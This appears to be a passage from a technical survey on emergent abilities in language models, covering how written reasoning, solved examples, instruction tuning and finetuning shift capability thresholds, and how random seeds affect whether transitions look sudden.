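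The slope changes most on Object Counting. The width estimated from the smallest and largest models falls from 8.2 OOMs with direct answers to 2.8 with reasoning. But the direct-answer score rises only 4 points from 62 to 540 billion parameters, so it may be levelling off below 60%. If so, reasoning raised the score at which models level off, and the 8.2 OOM width for direct answers is meaningless.

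Direct answers plausibly have a lower accuracy ceiling because a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before answering. Each token of written reasoning gives it another pass, in which it can read its earlier results. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that an answer with written reasoning takes up to ten times as much compute to produce as a direct one.

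### Why reasoning can hurt small models

Written reasoning lowered the average BBH score by 5.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.2 for the standard 62-billion one. It raised the average by 3.9 points for the longer-trained 62-billion model and by 8.0 for the largest model. The curves with and without reasoning therefore cross between 2.9 × 10²³ and 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat above the 10²³ FLOP at which reasoning began to help LaMDA. *UL2* (2022) reports that reasoning lowered BBH scores by 3 to 4 points for two other instruction-tuned models, with 11 and 20 billion parameters.

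One cause is that small models often fail to finish their reasoning. A model that answers a multiple-choice question directly can guess, but one that reasons first has to complete its argument and state an answer that the scoring program recognises. On a BBH task about translation errors, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.2% when answering directly and 0% with written reasoning.

The problem is clearer in a second version of that model, which Jerry Wei and colleagues had trained further on examples with arbitrary symbols in place of the normal labels. It scored 51.6% on Web of Lies with direct answers and 3.6% with reasoning. Answering yes or no at random would give 50%, so when the model used reasoning, it almost certainly gave neither answer most of the time.

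Errors also accumulate over the steps of an argument, as they do over the tokens of an exact-match answer. If a two-option question took five independent steps and any wrong step led to a wrong answer, reasoning would beat guessing only once the model got each step right more than 87% of the time. Real models do better than this because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer by chance.

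Both problems pull down the low end of the curve while large models gain at the top, so the curve gets steeper. Across BBH, scores rise by 12 points per OOM with direct answers and by 19 with reasoning. Converting these slopes to widths is less straightforward, because a model that doesn't finish its answer scores below chance:

| Prompt | Assumed floor | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25% | 5.4 OOMs |
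| Reasoning | 25% | 3.0 OOMs |
| Reasoning | 0% | 5.4 OOMs |

The true floor for reasoning is between 0 and 25%, since small models finish only some of their answers. The steeper slope of the BBH average is therefore real, but it may reflect small models' trouble with the format more than a narrower transition in reasoning ability. Scoring by letter instead of full text creates a similar difficulty on MMLU.

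Reasoning also lowers scores on questions that need few steps. In *UL2*'s comparison, it lowered the MMLU score of the instruction-tuned PaLM 540B from 73.5% to 70.9%. The same model fell from 80.8% to 63.2% on a BBH task about humorous misspellings of names, and from 83.1% to 75.8% on one about sarcasm. Taking the most common answer from several attempts can recover some of the loss. *UL2* reports that in a brief experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model, this raised the score with reasoning from 53.9% to 57.1%, compared with 55.4% for direct answers.

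### Solved examples and instruction tuning

Davidson and colleagues express the benefit of such techniques as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Its logarithm is the saving in the formula above, at one particular score:

| Technique | Benchmark | Gain in compute | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
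| Solved examples in the prompt | PIQA and CoQA | about 2 times | 0.3 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | over 26 times | over 1.4 |
| Written reasoning | GSM8K and some other tests | about 9 times | about 1 |
| Written reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | over 67 times | over 1.8 |
| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | over 3,900 times | over 3.6 |
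| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Some other language tests | over 130 times | over 2.1 |
| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Many other language tests | none | 0 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on demonstrations and human preferences, using about 0.3% as much compute as GPT-3's original training. Davidson and colleagues took all these figures from other teams' results and have little confidence in any single one. Many are lower bounds, because a small model with the technique beat the largest model without it. The team also found that written reasoning helped more recent models less. On BBH, the effect of written reasoning changes sign with model size, so a single factor can't describe it.

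A rough comparison on BBH suggests that instruction tuning greatly reduces the training compute needed for some tasks but hardly changes it for others. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* reports that the untuned PaLM 540B scored 69.1% on the sarcasm task with five solved examples. The instruction-tuned PaLM 8B got the same score with three examples, so tuning made up for a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude in training compute. But on a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the untuned PaLM 540B scored 44.0%, and even the tuned PaLM 62B scored only 17.2%.

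Solved examples in the prompt help large models more than small ones, so they can also make a curve steeper. Lu and colleagues (2023) attribute many emergent abilities to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training. If they are right, one general ability could cause sudden rises on many unrelated tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that this general ability need not appear suddenly itself.

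The same survey describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training models on text in a new language. In-context learning collapsed almost completely within the first 2,000 steps. The models still learned to predict text in the new language, but the abilities that would normally follow did not emerge. A model can therefore stay at chance on a test because it can't use the examples in its prompt, even when it knows the language. However, this experiment is about models losing in-context learning, and they may first acquire it in a different way.

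Prompts can also reverse inverse scaling. Jason Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt for the four tasks where PaLM still got worse with size. With the example, scores on three tasks fell and then recovered as size increased, while scores on Redefine stayed flat. When the example included reasoning, scores on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and NeQA rose with size. On Redefine, this was mainly because reasoning made the small models worse. Scores on Modus Tollens became almost perfect at every size from 1 to 540 billion parameters, so there was no transition to measure.

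### Finetuning as a forecast

If training on a task moves its threshold to smaller models, the size of the move might reveal where the threshold would be without that training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They finetuned (further trained) many checkpoints on different numbers of examples from a task, up to the full set. More examples moved the threshold further towards weaker models.

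They describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, and as a straight line after that:

$$\text{performance} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

Here B is the flat score and A the slope of the line. The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + c$$

Snell and colleagues fit the constants k, a and c to the finetuned models. To forecast the threshold for ordinary prompting, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt, so a prompt with five examples counts as a training set of five.

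Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were still at or close to chance without finetuning, they predicted thresholds that the larger models later confirmed. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true threshold, in the units of loss. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed:

| Benchmark | Factor of training compute in advance | OOMs |
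|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 0.3 |

These factors measure how far ahead the forecast reached, not how far finetuning moved the threshold. Snell and colleagues measured that shift in units of loss, and converting it to compute would require each model's loss curve.

The test for success was also generous. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens has a reducible loss of about 0.42, and cutting that by 0.1 would take about six times the compute, or 0.8 OOMs. A forecast could therefore count as a success and still be wrong by more than its lead, though many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

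Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS, on which even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16%. After finetuning the three Llama 2 models, they predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but nobody could check the prediction. They don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model, or bring out an ability the model already has. The difference matters for forecasting because a few examples can't bring out an ability the model lacks.

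### Models that reason by default

By early 2025, the best models scored over 90% on BBH, well above the 70% that Zhang and colleagues estimate is attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. They objected that eight of the original tasks have only two possible answers, that the questions are short, and that some tasks have shortcuts. In a drawing task, for example, three line commands always mean a triangle.

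They made the new tasks harder until two Gemini models, one of them a reasoning model that needs no special prompt, both scored below 70% on each. The table includes the successors of the three BBH tasks above, with GPT-4o as the ordinary model and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as the reasoning models:

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 0% | 6.5% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
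| Temporal Sequences | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Web of Lies | 5.5% | 14.5% | 29.5% | 43.0% |
| Zebra Puzzles (logic grids) | 15.4% | 32.0% | 8.0% | 67.5% |
| Causal Understanding | 38.0% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| SARC Triples (sarcasm) | 12.5% | 38.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |

The pattern from BBH still holds after the change in training. Scores on counting, planning and arithmetic rise enormously, while scores on causal judgement and sarcasm stay the same or fall. GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than reasoning, so the differences between their scores only roughly measure its effect.

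Some models also still fail to finish their reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below chance came from models that wrote past the length at which they stayed coherent and never reached an answer. Long reasoning can therefore push even a large model's score below chance when the problem is hard enough.

Across all the questions, guessing gives 8.4%, the best ordinary model scored 23.9% and o3-mini scored 54.2%. The two models got 17% and 50% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Kazemi and colleagues' headline figures for them are lower, at 9.8% and 44.8%, because they use a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to a model's weakest tasks. A harmonic mean shouldn't be mixed with ordinary averages in a width calculation. OpenAI also hasn't published o3-mini's training compute, so these scores aren't enough to calculate a width.

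All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes the strongest reasoning models' scores on the benchmark as modest.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tries to express the benefit of reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain. It describes its estimates as highly uncertain, partly because pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training are hard to find, but reports fairly strong evidence of a very large gain on some benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Converting these rates into a shift in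 OOMs would require knowing how fast training compute grew in each group.

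## The same model trained many times from different random seeds

Two training runs with the same design, data and compute don't produce identical models if their random seeds differ. The seed, a number that starts the program's random number generator, determines the initial parameter values and usually the order of the training text. Developers of large models rarely train the same size more than once, so nearly all the widths so far come from one seed per size. If the outcome depends on the seed, a jump between two sizes may be partly luck. Repeating the runs with new seeds can show whether it was, and whether some transitions are sharp after all.

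### Two outcomes from one design

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add or to count. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 and were tested on sequences of 60. The team trained 200 addition models and 250 counting models at every size, and models of the same size and task differed only in their seeds.

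The addition models formed two series, one with 1 to 12 layers and the other with 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. An attention head is a part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. Parameters grow with the square of the number of heads, so at equal training length the second series covers about 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute.

At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer sums. At larger sizes, the scores had two peaks, one for runs that failed and one for runs that succeeded, and the share of successful runs grew with size. The most common score therefore jumped at a particular size, while the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, except that successful runs appeared suddenly between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this sudden appearance as the minimum capacity the task requires. It came well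 before most runs succeeded.

They also plotted ordinary scaling curves, with one run per size. On the counting task, some seeds gave a smooth curve and others a sudden jump. The same seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, so each point on the curve is a separate draw. The curve jumps when one model comes from the failing group and the next larger one comes from the successful group.

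Average accuracy on counting fell and then rose as the models got wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. The same mechanism could produce U-shaped curves in large language models, but these experiments don't show that it does.

### A gradual average made of abrupt runs

Suppose that every run scores either 10% or 90%, and that the share of successful runs follows a logistic curve from 0.1 to 0.9 over 2 OOMs:

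| Compute relative to the midpoint | Share of runs that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 OOM | 10% | 18% |
| −0.5 OOMs | 25% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 OOMs | 75% | 70% |
| +1 OOM | 90% | 82% |

With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, the average score across seeds has a transition width of 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, even though no single model ever scores near 50%.

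A developer who trains one model at each of these five sizes has a 61% chance of seeing a single clean jump. From that jump, the developer would estimate a width of at most half an OOM, a quarter of the width of the average. The developer also has a 38% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

Gaps between model sizes add to the problem. GPT-3's scores on three-digit subtraction imply a width of at most about 1.0 OOM, but they come from only one pair of runs. In the example, a run half an OOM below the midpoint fails, and a run half an OOM above it succeeds 56% of the time. A single pair can therefore suggest a width of 1 OOM or less when the average over seeds takes 2 OOMs.

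### How many runs it takes to tell

If there is a sharp threshold in scale, all runs of the same size should have the same outcome. In the example, six runs at the midpoint would have a 97% chance of including at least one success and one failure. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing both takes 11 runs at half an order of magnitude from the midpoint, and 29 runs at one order of magnitude.

A developer who doesn't know where the midpoint is can spread the runs over all five sizes. With one run per size, the results would be consistent with a sharp threshold 62% of the time. This falls to 12% with two runs per size and 2.5% with three. Three runs per size, or fifteen in total, are therefore enough, and they take three times the compute of an ordinary model family.

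Measuring the width of the gradual transition takes many more runs. If the share of successes rose over 1 OOM instead of 2, it would be 10% rather than 25% at half an OOM below the midpoint. Telling these two shares apart with reasonable reliability takes about 40 runs at that size.

These numbers assume that runs are independent. In experiments with small transformers, *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) found that success rates varied nine times as much across 24 seeds as would be expected from independent chance. Some seeds seem to do consistently better than others, so each run should use its own seed.

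The average is also a misleading forecast for someone about to train a single large model. In the example, an expected score of 50% means the model is equally likely to score 10% or 90%.

### Two peaks in language models

To look for the same pattern in real language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds per mixture.

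When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, one group of the smaller models stayed near zero while another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher, a level the larger model reached consistently at 10%. The loss on MMLU also showed the two groups at 10%, so the scoring rule alone can't explain them.

However, the models that scored near zero failed to produce a valid answer at all. Most of the gap between the groups is therefore below the 25% expected from chance, and reflects learning the answer format more than knowledge. Also, randomising the last layers tests how a damaged model recovers, which may differ from how complete training runs vary across seeds.

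In another experiment, small models learned from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On a test that distinguished the rules, the outcome of a single run was less predictable for the larger models. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, while most with six layers scored 100% but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

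### Sudden learning during training

Baherwani and colleagues looked at when an ability appears within a run. They used 50 Pythia runs, ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and tested one prompt for each of four tasks:

- repeating a string
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence

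A task counted as solved once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to, but at different points in training. Larger models solved the tasks earlier on average.

To find out what changed inside a model, they compared the first checkpoint that solved a task with the one before it:

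1. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and recorded which tokens each attention head in the later one attended to.
2. They imposed one head's pattern on the earlier checkpoint, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.
3. They repeated this for every head, then imposed the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together. They excluded heads that were merely shifting their attention to the first token.

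Giving the earlier checkpoint the later one's attention patterns recovered most of the later one's performance, so the earlier checkpoint could evidently already do the rest of the task. But the experiment brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps. It also needed attention patterns from a model that had already learned the task, so it can't elicit an ability that no available model has.

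Experiments on artificial tasks support the same explanation. In one, models had to predict the next state of each cell in a row from the current states of its neighbours. When the row had 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers biased their attention towards the right cells. Models with more heads also did better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That could explain why larger language models learn earlier and more reliably.

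These results may not hold for larger models or harder tasks. Baherwani and colleagues point out that their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Results also varied between prompts. All ten of the largest models could repeat the string in the main test, but a follow-up with several strings includes only the seven runs that could repeat all of them. The sudden jumps fit the quantization model, in which models learn skills one at a time, but scores on a benchmark with thousands of different questions could still improve smoothly.

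### Abilities with predictable timing

Some sudden changes depend very little on the seed. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that these heads form after about

$$e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens, where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the length of a sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing was similar across three seeds in each of six setups.

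Howe (2026) tested more seeds in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint. Thirty two-layer models trained on an artificial language all acquired the copying ability associated with induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 0.12 OOMs of compute. Even the average over all 30 runs therefore goes from 10% to 90% success in less than 0.12 OOMs, which is a sharp transition. Howe could also forecast each run's jump, typically 975 steps in advance, from an attention head that formed earlier.

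The difference from the string-repeating task may come from how often the ability helps predict the training data. Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, and *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) finds that repetition can help small models learn attention patterns much faster. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that when models learned harder tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds, although they always learned the easy tasks first.

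### Whether larger runs vary as much

Most of the Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Its results are more reassuring, because average accuracy on benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. The only exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, both of which had sudden spikes in loss during training.

The individual answers were less consistent. On two science benchmarks, agreement between pairs of runs was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Luck on individual questions can cancel out in the average score. If each of 1,000 questions were an independent coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between runs. The score can jump only if many questions depend on the same skill, such as answering with a letter.

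The largest set of repeated runs is from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, or about 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP each, changing only the initial parameters:

| Benchmark | Chance | Average final score | Typical standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 70.1% | 0.2 points |
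| TriviaQA | 0% | 42.7% | 0.5 points |
| HumanEval | 0% | 11.9% | 1.1 points |
| GSM8K | 0% | 4.1% | 0.4 points |
| MMLU, scored by letter | 25% | 25.9% | 0.6 points |
| MMLU, scored by full text | 25% | 37.5% | 0.2 points |

On HellaSwag and TriviaQA, the models were partway between chance and saturation and still scored almost the same. On the Apple curve for HellaSwag, a difference of 0.2 points corresponds to about a hundredth of an order of magnitude of compute. This is strong evidence that different seeds don't lead to two separate outcomes in the overall scores on these two benchmarks. On GSM8K and MMLU scored by letter, the runs ended before the 10% mark, so we can't tell from them how much the seed matters during the steep part of the curve.

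The two MMLU scores also support the idea that the answer format delays the rise, since the models could identify some answers by their full text but not by letter. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At about 800 billion tokens, its letter score jumped and overtook its full-text score, and the probability it assigned to the right answer jumped too. By the 6ND estimate, the jump came at 6.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 10^22.8, which is at the upper end of the range estimated from the Chinchilla models for MMLU's 10% mark.

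Other repeated runs have the same gap. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that the seed can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters, but all of these models still scored at chance on simple two-step reasoning. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters differed by only 0.5 points on average across many tests, which could hide larger differences on a single test.

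A direct test would repeat the 13-billion-parameter run with six seeds and compare their letter scores near 800 billion tokens. If the timing of the jump is random and about half the runs have jumped by then, the six would almost certainly include some that have jumped and some that haven't. Training all six to a trillion tokens would take about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one and a half times the training compute of GPT-3.
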